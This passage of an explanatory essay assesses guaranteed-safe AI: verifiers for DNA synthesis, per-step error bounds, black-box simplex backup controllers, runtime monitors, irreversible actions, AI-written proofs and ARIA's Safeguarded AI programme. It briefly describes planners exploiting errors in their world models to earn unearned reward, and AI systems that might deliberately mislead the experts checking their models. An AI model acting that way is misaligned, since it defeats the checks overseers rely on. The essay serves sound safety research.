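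That second example also requires the machine to accept sequences that are good for human health. This matters because a switched-off machine would satisfy a specification that only forbids dangerous sequences.

Ammann answers Dickson with the cell-entry bound, which requires checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This replaces a simulation of the body with a long list of small checks. Ammann is right that a safety bound does not need the precise prediction that Dickson's argument is about. But the bound has to be sound, and the influenza example showed that a list of membrane proteins does not include every way into a cell. Even a complete list would not be enough, because a toxin can poison someone and a crop disease can cause a famine without any virus entering a human cell.

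Besides gene therapies, the bound forbids many drugs that act by attaching to proteins on the cell surface. Ammann acknowledges this and proposes that researchers build a collection of antibodies, each able to neutralise one of the proteins that the check flags. The machine could then permit more sequences, refusing only those for which nobody can find an antibody. A monitoring network would check the environment for the flagged sequences that the machine had allowed.

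This would approve many more sequences, but the new bound would show that doctors could treat an infection, rather than that the virus cannot infect people, as the original bound was meant to show. The new guarantee would depend on whether the network detects the infection in time, clinics can make enough of the antibody, and the antibody works as well in patients as in the laboratory. Ammann offers the scheme partly as an illustration.

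Omohundro's answer was to use a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. He wrote that he and Tegmark had not proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, he suggested that a governing body could cryptographically sign approved sequences and the synthesis machine would check the signature. He noted that people can now buy these machines for a few thousand dollars with no such control, while risky work in biohazard laboratories already needs approval from human committees.

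This is a reasonable reading of the sentence about synthesis machines, but it does not fit the same passage's claim that biochemical design AI would produce only provably safe designs. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore applies only to the part of the proposal about synthesis machines.

The list is also the easiest bound to compute, since comparing two sequences takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. The burden falls on the board and on researchers who want a new sequence. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it by a single letter, and a biologist may want to test all of them. At one hour per variant, the board would need 3,000 hours to review them. It could approve whole families of similar sequences at once, but would then need a reason to believe that every member is harmless. It would also have to consider what customers could make by combining approved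 sequences.

| What the machine checks | Is the bound sound? | Useful work it forbids | Cost of computing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on a simulated human body | only if the biology is complete and correct | little | far out of reach |
| Whether a virus could enter human cells | not for entry by routes off the list, or for harm without entry | gene therapies and many drugs | tens of thousands of difficult simulations per virus |
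| Whether the sequence is a listed pathogen | for the listed pathogens only | research on those pathogens | very low |
| Whether a board has approved the sequence | if the board is right about every sequence and combination | anything the board has not reviewed | very low, plus the board's time |

The two simpler checks take little effort because people have already done the biology. Neither can establish whether a new sequence is dangerous, the question Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider out of reach.

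### Counting what a verifier approves

Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general objection in his comment on Ammann's essay. Speaking of AI systems in open domains, he calls it risible to claim that sound bounds can be feasible without being vacuous. Other areas of engineering do have such bounds. The rule for following distance, for example, is sound under its assumptions and still lets traffic move. Neither he nor Ammann gives a figure that would settle the matter for AI systems in open domains.

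A suitable figure would be the fraction of useful tasks that the verifier permits:

permitted fraction = value of the useful tasks it approves / value of all the useful tasks submitted

The usefulness of a cautious bound can be measured by the share of tasks it permits. A vacuous bound, which is too loose to show that any action is safe, scores zero. The tasks must be ones that people actually request, because counting every possible task gives absurd results. There are about 10¹²⁰ DNA sequences of 200 letters, so any list of approved sequences that people could write would include practically none of them, yet a list of a few thousand might cover much of what a hospital laboratory orders.

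The fraction of useful tasks a verifier approves means little by itself, because a verifier that approves everything scores 100 per cent. The test therefore also needs harmful tasks, all of which a sound verifier must reject. Even rejecting them all would be limited evidence of soundness. With 95 per cent confidence, a verifier that rejects 1,000 randomly chosen harmful tasks could still approve up to about 0.3 per cent of such tasks, and an adversary would not choose at random. Someone other than the verifier's developers should choose both sets of tasks before the developers fix their assumptions. Otherwise the developers could narrow the assumptions until the useful tasks passed.

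The result should also be compared with that of a simpler rule, such as an approved list. The list needs no model of biology, so a world model of disease is worth building only if it permits more useful orders than the list does, without letting harmful ones through. The same applies to an AI agent on the web, where the simpler rule might be a ban on submitting forms. Hatfield-Dodds has said that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. A good candidate for that project would be a verifier that clearly outperformed the simpler rule on tasks he chose.

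## Whether guarantees over short periods are enough

A cautious model can still be wrong, and the longer an AI system acts on it, the more chances there are for an error to matter. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI therefore suggest proving safety only for a short period, such as the next minute or day, and renewing the proof if nothing has gone wrong. Whether this works depends mostly on the state of the world when each guarantee runs out.

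### How fast a guarantee decays

Dalrymple and colleagues state without proof a (1 − ε)ⁿ bound for a system proved safe over n steps in a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step.

A step counts as good if what really happens is something the model allows. The first step is good with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is, the second is also good with probability at least 1 − ε, so both are good with probability at least (1 − ε)². By the same reasoning, all n steps are good with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If they are all good, the real run is one of the model's runs, so the proof covers it.

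The formula does not require errors to be independent, but ε has to limit the chance of an error at each step whatever has happened before. Suppose a model is certain to fail exactly once in 1,000 steps, at a random moment. Before the run starts, the chance of failure at any particular step is one in 1,000. With that as ε, the formula would give a 37 per cent chance of no failure, when the true chance is zero. As the run goes on without a failure, the chance of one at the next step rises, until failure is certain at the last step. If engineers know only the overall chance for each step, they have to add those chances up, which guarantees only a 1 − nε chance of no failure, or zero in this example.

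Bian and Abate (2017) prove in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* that if two probabilistic models can match each other's moves to within ε, the probability of any property over k steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. No smaller bound holds for all such models. But under another definition of per-step error in the literature, the probabilities of reaching a given state can differ completely after two steps, however small ε is.

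If ε is one in a thousand at every step, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is about 37 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year of one-second steps (about 31.5 million) needs an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. These are minimum probabilities, not forecasts. Most modelling errors do no harm, so a system with a poor guarantee may run safely for years.

### An AI system that finds the errors

The value of ε also depends on what the AI system does. A search for the best-looking plan is far more likely than a random choice to pick a plan that the model gets wrong, as the example of a million plans showed. An engineer who measured ε on random choices could therefore greatly underestimate it.

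*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation, in which a policy trained inside a learned model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and use them to earn high scores that do not carry over to the real environment.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a large set of policies nearly always contains a pair in which one policy earns more reward than the other in the model but less in reality. The only exception is when every pair compares the same way in both. This holds even if all the policies are close to the best. The theorem covers only finite environments, and it concerns reward, not whether either policy causes an accident.

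The same paper works out how far ahead a planner can safely look. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any outcome, over all states and actions. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and r is the largest mistake in total reward that the designer will tolerate. The safe horizon is then

H = ½ × (1 + r + √((1 − r)² + 4r/δ))

With r = 1, H is about 33 steps when δ is one in a thousand and about 1,000 steps when δ is one in a million. A model a thousand times as accurate therefore allows planning only about thirty times as far ahead.

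δ is the largest error over all states and actions, so it holds whatever policy the AI system follows. A safety guarantee needs an ε that is also a worst case over all states and actions. Such an ε is hard to get from data, which seldom cover every state.

Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores on a simulated task in which a two-part arm has to swing upright. The differences were small over ten test episodes in each of three training runs. The paper attributes this to the program looking only a short way ahead and making a new plan at every step. This is only one simple task, but it is some evidence that not every planner seriously exploits errors in its model.

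### What renewal adds

Dividing a year into days does not by itself improve the bound, because multiplying 365 daily guarantees gives the same figure as one calculation for the year. Renewing the guarantee helps only if something useful happens between periods.

New measurements can help by narrowing the range of possible states. Short periods also make it possible to stop the system before an error causes harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. Suppose this arrangement makes all but one in a thousand modelling errors harmless. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of a harmful error falls to one in a million per step, and the guarantee for 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 99.9 per cent. But the designers now need evidence that only one in a thousand modelling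 errors would be harmful, even among those that the AI system tends to seek out.

The period also cannot be shorter than the time it takes to reach safety. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) discusses this for self-driving cars and, in its evaluation, uses emergency braking at 4 metres per second squared as a compromise. A car travelling at 15 metres per second takes 3.75 seconds to stop at that rate, so the verifier has to consider everything other road users could do in that time. Braking twice as hard halves the time and lets the car drive less cautiously, but makes each emergency stop rougher for passengers.

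### Always keeping a way out

The black-box simplex architecture uses checks over short periods to give a safety guarantee with no time limit. It builds on the older simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified "advanced" controller with a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. That proof is difficult for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for it, so neither controller has to be verified in advance.

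For a self-driving car, each step would go as follows.

1. The advanced controller proposes one command, such as driving on for another half-second.
2. The backup controller adds commands that would then bring the car to safety, such as pulling over and stopping.
3. A decision module uses a model of the car to check the whole plan. The car must be safe at every step, and must stay safe if it repeats the last command forever.
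4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the plan it stored before.

The car starts with a safe plan, such as staying parked. After that, the module replaces the plan only with another that has passed, so there is always one to follow. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe however badly the two controllers behave, provided the decision module and the model are correct. The advanced controller doesn't have to be safe over a long period, as long as its next command leaves the system somewhere the backup plan can still work.

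A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the car would stay parked. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the advanced controller keeps full control if it always leaves a way out, the backup controller always finds that way out, and the module always recognises it.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses almost the same rule for cars that cannot see everything around them. The car follows an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, whatever the other road users do. In practice the program, like SanDRA, assumes that these road users obey certain traffic rules.

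### Experiments with backup plans

In one simulated test of Mehmood and colleagues' design, 12 robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the advanced controller's plan ten times, and every robot arrived without a collision. The closest any two robots came was 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed was 1.7.

The harder tests used F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle, with a new decision every two seconds. The backup controller was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The table compares these networks working alone with the same networks inside the black-box design, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

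| Aircraft | State variables | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 64 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | 240 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft much further out of their way.

The model of 15 aircraft has 240 variables, 16 times as many as the largest nonlinear model in the 2026 verification competition. The comparison is misleading because the decision module simulated only a single run from a known state with no disturbances. Accounting for uncertainty would require computing a reachable set, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that existing tools could do this for 15 aircraft. They included uncertainty for seven robots, using a linear model with 28 variables, and those checks took about two milliseconds.

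Simulation speed is another constraint. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 in turn, it would get through about seven seconds of each one's flight between decisions, probably too little for a plan that includes a long turn. Running the simulations in parallel would help. The half-foot margin in the last row is also tiny, since each aircraft covers that distance in less than a thousandth of a second. Protection from small modelling errors comes from the 1,500-foot limit itself, which is three times the usual threshold for a near-collision.

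*SafetyNet* (2021) reports drives through downtown San Francisco with a machine-learned planner, a fallback program and human safety drivers. The fallback took control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. The paper also reports that, outside those drives, the fallback missed a small proportion of planner failures, mostly because it did not limit how close the car came to lane boundaries or fully allow for uncertainty about other drivers. In one case, an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed when the car was already near the edge of its lane.

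*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a wheeled robot with an older kind of simplex controller. On a gently curving path, the robot never needed its backup controller. The sharp turns of a square path created worst cases that the reachability analysis did not cover, and a 12.45-second waiting time kept the robot under the backup controller for long stretches. The paper also reports running the system on a real robot.

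### Why a guarantee needs a monitor

Runtime monitoring is useful even when a system has a safety guarantee, because the proof shows only that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. One critic of guaranteed-safe AI likes runtime monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee, which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

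Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, derive such monitors from the verified model and prove that the monitors check the right conditions. In a simple example, a positive quantity x grows at the rate x² + x. Successive measurements of 2 and 3 fit this model, but a fall from 2 to 1.9 contradicts it, so the proof no longer applies, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet.

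The monitor has to raise the alarm early. Software can often go back to an earlier state after an error, but in the physical world, Mitsch and Platzer write, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". If a car must stay at least one foot from other cars, a monitor that waits until the gap is one foot may raise the alarm too late to prevent a collision, so it has to check the stopping distance instead.

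They prove that a fallback can always deal with a bad command if it replaces the command before the machine acts on it. For an error in the model of the physics, their proof assumes that the fallback takes over as the error begins, but a real monitor has to wait for a measurement. The delay may not matter. In the hospital warehouse, the model allows the stock to shift by 5 units and the margin is 100, so a shift of 8 would reveal the error with 92 units to spare. But if the first shift the monitor detected were 150, it would be too late.

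The people running the UK's research programme on guaranteed-safe AI have kept monitoring in their plans for this reason. Dalrymple (2024) recommends it in *Safeguarded AI* even for a neural network that a verifier has already certified, to detect differences between the real environment and the model of it. Ammann describes it as an extra layer of defence in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*.

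### Actions that nobody can take back

A backup works only if someone knows of a safe state, the backup can reach it, and signs of harm appear early enough to act on. Open-ended actions often fail at least one of these conditions.

| Action | Safe state | Backup | When harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an aircraft | on the ground, or circling for a while | a flight path checked in advance | usually before a collision |
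| Running a power grid | supply and demand in balance | reserve power, or cutting off some customers | within seconds |
| Publishing a message | none, once people have read it | deletion or a correction | minutes to years later, if ever |
| Making a financial trade | no risky holdings | more trades, at whatever price is available | at once, or years later |

Aircraft suit the design best. Mehmood and colleagues suggest having them circle to give people time to intervene, although an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low.

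A power grid can't be shut off safely, because a blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment, but it does have well-tested backups. When Britain lost several sources of power almost at once on 9 August 2019, automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the grid. Engineers reconnected them within an hour, though some trains stood still for much longer. Real-time power dispatch is on Dalrymple's list of possible early applications, and it is a sensible choice if the specification treats a small blackout as an acceptable way to prevent a large one.

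A message is much harder to recover from. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The agency denied the story within minutes, but American share prices had already fallen by about 1 per cent. Prices soon recovered, but people who had sold at the bottom did not get their money back. That message was easy to recognise as false, but it took about 70 days for anyone at Anthropic to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. An AI system that needed new approval every day would have been approved about 70 times in that period.

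Stopping does not undo a trade either. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. When the orders stopped, the firm held unwanted shares worth billions of dollars, and getting rid of them brought its losses to more than 460 million dollars. The firm had no tested backup, and even a perfect one could only have limited the loss.

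A model may therefore have to cover a longer period than the deployment itself. A message takes a second to send, but its effects can continue for years, and a proof that it is harmless has to cover those years. Verification for an aircraft can stop at the end of the backup plan because the plan leaves the aircraft somewhere safe, but a rumour has no such endpoint.

Designers can instead check the action before it takes effect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that request changes to a company's cloud systems. A gate holds each change until a set of checks approves it. The gate can strictly enforce this procedure, but the judgement that a change is sensible remains probabilistic. Holding a message for ten minutes would work similarly, and would help only if someone could recognise the harm in that time.

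Harm can also build up too slowly for any single check to catch. Suppose an AI system manages irrigation, and its weekly check covers only whether the wells will have enough water for the coming week. If the water table falls by two centimetres a week, the system could pass every check for ten years while the water table fell by more than ten metres. The black-box design would prevent this if someone had included groundwater in the model and the verifier had to show each week that the remaining water could sustain the farm indefinitely.

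The safe mode can disappear in the same gradual way. If a hospital lets an AI system schedule its staff for five years, there may be nobody left who can do it by hand. Switching the system off would then be dangerous, even though it was a good backup on the first day. To keep that backup, the hospital would have to keep training people to do the scheduling and have them practise with the AI system switched off.

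## Whether AI can supply the missing models and proofs

Until recently, people did most of the work behind a verified system by hand. For example, they derived the safe-region formulas for aircraft collision avoidance and inserted the boundaries that kept CORA's reachable set small. This work is so slow that few systems would ever get a proof that way, even with a sound method.

Somebody has to write the model, show that it fits the world, state the specification and find the proof. AI systems have become very good at finding proofs. They can also draft models and specifications, but a draft is only useful if someone can tell whether it is right, and AI has helped much less with that.

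### The disagreement over timing

In 2024 Dickson argued that AI would help decisively only once it was superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything, and that developers would need the guarantees before then. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI by 2026 to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate, and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Ammann pointed to miniF2F, a set of competition problems written for proof checkers, on which success rates had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year.

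Ammann was also counting on AI to help write models. An AI assistant could suggest parts of a model, or work out its surprising consequences to help an expert notice mistakes. Ammann did not want to automate the job completely and wanted experts to be able to check the whole model, because an AI system might make errors or deliberately mislead people.

Omohundro and Ammann were right about proofs. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) recounts a conversation with a fellow computer scientist, Lance Fortnow, on 1 September 2026. Gasarch planned to write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Both thought that might take a while. A week later, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow.

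### Proofs that a computer has checked

Many of the new results come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. As with a gatekeeper, the check doesn't depend on who or what found the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. They include a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a faster way to multiply matrices, both with Lean proofs. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. That is a remarkable success rate on problems that experts had failed to solve, but a safety engineer usually needs one particular theorem and can't substitute whichever ones the AI manages to prove.

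Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Verification programs often translate their questions into such lists, where the variables describe a circuit's input and the conditions describe a failure. If no values satisfy the list, no input causes the failure.

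The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Fortnow, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as

2^(K × n × log log n / √log n)

where K is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough problems the algorithm beats 2^(cn) for every c. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

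The algorithm will not make verifiers any faster. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it does better than trying every possibility only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large.

The refutation is still good evidence about the proving bottleneck, because it shows that AI can find a proof that specialists looked for and missed, once someone has stated the question exactly. It is weaker evidence about engineering proofs, which are often hard because they are long. For the coupled oscillators or the power grid, an AI system might find a much shorter argument, or write out the long arithmetic that people would otherwise do by hand. But if an accident is possible in the model, no safety proof exists.

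### Verified software

Software has gained most from AI so far. ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals describes how much labor verification used to take. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, which translates code into processor instructions, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

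Between 2012 and 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, whose teams built verified flight-control software, including software for a helicopter with people on board. Expert attackers tried to break the software and failed.

In a 2025 benchmark, researchers gave ordinary language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that it met the specification. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (which checks Rust programs), and 27 per cent in Lean. The models tested are now more than a year old.

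A more realistic example is zlib, a compression library that almost every computer uses. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that a team at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. The team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The proof covers only the Lean version, not the C code that those computers already run.

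A verified program still depends on components that may have no proof. A compiler can introduce errors, and a chip can leak secrets through the timing of its operations. To include the chip in a proof, engineers need a formal model of what each of its instructions does. For many chips, the only description is a prose manual hundreds of pages long, and engineers discover its ambiguities when two implementations disagree.

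So models are missing even for parts of computers. But a chip's designers can decide what an ambiguous sentence in its specification should mean and build the next chip to match, whereas nobody can settle a question about the immune system by deciding the answer.

### Certificates for control systems

For physical systems, AI can search for the formula on which a proof depends. One common kind is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system moves, much as friction drains a swinging pendulum's energy until it hangs still. Take the equations

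x′ = −x + y
y′ = −x − y

In a system where the quantity V = x² + y² always falls at the rate 2V, x and y both shrink towards zero. Checking this takes a line of algebra, but no general method finds such formulas, called Lyapunov functions, for nonlinear systems. In 2024 Alfarano, Charton and Hayat trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to propose them. It found some for small systems that existing algorithms could not handle.

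Ammann's revised plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme goes further and proposes neural certificates, in which a trained neural network computes the quantity. The plan's example is a neural network that controls a power grid. It may be impossible to write down a formula that proves the grid stays stable, but AI could train a certificate that a small, trusted program could check.

Checking a neural certificate is harder than checking V above, because the checker has to show that the network's output falls at every state in a region. If it divides each variable's range into ten intervals and checks a million of the resulting cells per second, seven variables take ten seconds, but the power grid's 15 take about 32 years. Better checkers divide the region finely only where they have to, and some networks have a structure that makes checking easier. Still, a method of this kind handled only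 two variables in the comparison with SCORE. AI has made certificates easier to find, but there is much less evidence that it has made them fast to check for large nonlinear systems.

### Stating what to prove

A proof checker also cannot check whether a theorem means what its users think it means. The theorem about zlib, for example, would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged, because "decompressing" such a file gives back the original. Showing that zlib makes files smaller would require another theorem.

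People still do much of this checking. Szeider calculated when OpenAI's algorithm becomes useful and confirmed that the theorem OpenAI had stated in Lean matched the result it was meant to express. Confirming the match was possible because the subject has exact definitions. "Do no harm to patients" has no exact definition, so someone who translates it into mathematics has nothing equally precise to check the translation against.

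AI can help by looking for awkward cases, such as the program that leaves files unchanged. ARIA is funding tools that find counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and others that help people work out what they want. In a revised plan, Ammann expects people's attention to shift to specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, because the result increasingly depends on these and people have to read them carefully. Getting them right for a real system, Ammann writes, "remains genuinely hard".

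Some of the choices are also political. One form of specification in the plan limits how much an AI system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For example, a system that schedules surgery might be allowed to raise the risk of a dangerous delay by one in 100,000. The system can calculate how many patients that would affect, but patients, doctors and regulators have to decide whether the added risk is acceptable.

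### Models that AI writes

Language models can already write working models of simple worlds. Ammann cites WorldCoder, a 2024 system in which a language model explores an environment, writes a Python program to predict what each action will do, and revises the program when a prediction is wrong. In puzzles where a player pushes boxes around a grid, WorldCoder learned the rules from much less experience than standard machine-learning methods needed.

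Also in 2024, Li, Fox and Goodman had language models write probabilistic programs, or models that include chance, for real datasets. A language model proposed a program, a standard algorithm fitted it to the data, and a language model then criticised the fit and suggested changes. The resulting models were about as good as ones human experts had designed.

These results support Ammann's expectation that AI would speed up the writing, but they don't show that AI can write models reliably. In the test with models of games, few matched the reference exactly. The researchers could count the errors because they had a correct model to compare against, but nobody has one for an economy or a human body.

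The usual substitute for a proof is to test the model's predictions on data held back from training. This catches many errors, but a model can pass and still be dangerously wrong about actions that don't appear in the data.

### A house that is always at 20 degrees

Suppose an AI system has to control a house's heating, and the specification requires the indoor temperature to stay above zero so that the pipes don't freeze. It has records from ten years in which a thermostat kept the house at exactly 20 degrees by using more heat on colder days.

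Two models fit these records perfectly. In one, the indoor temperature is always 20, whatever the weather and the heater do. In the other, the house loses heat to the cold air outside and the heater replaces it:

rate of change = 0.1 × (outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) + heating

Temperatures are in degrees, and the rate is per hour.

In the constant-temperature model, the AI system can prove that switching the heater off is safe. The proof takes one line, since the temperature is always 20 and 20 is greater than zero. Lean would accept it because the conclusion follows from the model. But if the heat-loss model is right and it is −10 degrees outside, the house reaches freezing point about 11 hours after the heater shuts off.

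More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, and neither would a test on data the modellers had kept back, because the thermostat was working on those days too. An experiment would reveal it quickly. If someone switches the heater off for an hour when it is −10 outside, the heat-loss model predicts that the indoor temperature will fall to about 17 degrees, and the constant-temperature model predicts no change. A record of a winter day when the heater broke down would work equally well.

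A language model would probably avoid this mistake, because its training data includes a great deal about heaters. For well-studied machines, such data may be enough for AI to produce a good first draft of a model. It helps less with a new molecule or a new kind of market, which nobody has written about yet.

AI can also help design experiments by finding where two models disagree most, but some experiments would still be too slow or too dangerous. Engineers can cool a house by three degrees to test a model, but they should not send a message to a bank's depositors to find out whether it would cause a run. They could show the message to a few hundred volunteers instead. They would then have to assume that millions of depositors would react the same way, even though depositors can see one another queue and the volunteers can't.

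### How Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was supposed to bring all this work together. Dalrymple planned in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in places such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA (2024) announced three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, said a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety".

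ARIA's theory projects came first, and its list of them has 22 entries, seven of which have closed. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for describing world models, specifications and proofs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on applications, and ARIA's original call for these teams had suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

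In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities the programme needed, and that he would probably not have selected any of the teams applying for the money.

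ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, though the nine application teams could finish their existing projects. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. That plan depended on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, which the speed of AI progress had ruled out, according to ARIA's programme page.

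Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser, and published the revised plan in May 2026. Another reason for the change, according to the plan, was that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. ARIA therefore aimed to make society more resilient to AI without a gatekeeper. It has since awarded £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help generate proofs for production software and hardware. Their targets range from programs that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

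### What the application projects produced

SAILS, the application project that ARIA describes in most detail, concerns the supply of medicines. Its leaders, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. They built a software library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, identified promising uses for AI, and are now working with companies to build and test them.

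This is useful groundwork, especially the interviews, because people who run a supply chain know about problems that don't appear in its data. But ARIA's account includes no theorem about a supply chain and no AI controller that a verifier has approved. Its programme pages also list no verified controller for an energy network, a transport system or a hospital. The projects were the first phase, and ARIA dropped the second before any team could show whether its models would support a proof.

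### A retreat or a sensible order of work

A sceptic can reasonably call the new plan a retreat. The programme set out to get guarantees about AI acting in the physical world, but most of its new application money is for software. Hatfield-Dodds had already said that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda", though he added that it could be part of one.

The revised plan also has more modest aims for the subjects that are hardest to model. It still lists weather, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy as possible applications, but says that work on them may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A model is consistent if it does not contradict itself. One model in which masks halve the spread of a disease and another in which they have no effect can both be consistent, so a health service could not choose between them on consistency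 alone. Checking for consistency would still be useful, because large models written by many people often contradict themselves.

But ARIA has good reasons to start with software. An attack over a network consists of bits, so engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker could send. They can also test a program thousands of times a day, while a trial on a power grid may take months. The need is also urgent. According to the call for proposals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and a later model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that now link power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

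Starting with software is therefore sensible for anyone who wants to reduce harm soon. ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern speed, urgency and politics, not a failed attempt to model a power grid, so the change is weak evidence that world models are infeasible. Success with firewalls would not show that world models are feasible either, because proving a firewall correct doesn't require a model of what people do with the messages it lets through.

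### The missing prototypes

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and declined an offer to co-author it. In 2025 he called the approach "vaporware", meaning a product announced but never delivered. Someone replied that this criticism was unfair less than a year after the proposal appeared. They said nobody had promised major projects for 2024, and several researchers had planned to work on concepts first and wait for AI that could write formal mathematics.

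AI that can help write models and proofs now exists, so pointing to future AI is a weaker reply to the size gap than it was. The complaint that verification only handles small systems is out of date for software, since AI has helped produce a verified version of a library that people use, but it still holds for world models. The self-driving rules and backup controllers that work in tests rely on models that engineers wrote, and no one has demonstrated a general AI agent whose open-ended actions a verifier checks against an AI-written model of their consequences.

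The cybersecurity projects should at least produce results that outsiders can judge. ARIA's call sets out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent group then spends a week trying to break it. The attackers can read everything the team has written. They look for flaws the proof doesn't rule out, such as an incomplete specification, an overlooked method of attack, or a false assumption about the hardware. The last week is for learning from the attack and choosing a harder target.

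The programme runs until the end of 2027. Under Ammann's plan, ARIA may hold another call for applications that year, and could return to power grids and other physical systems if the tools have improved enough.
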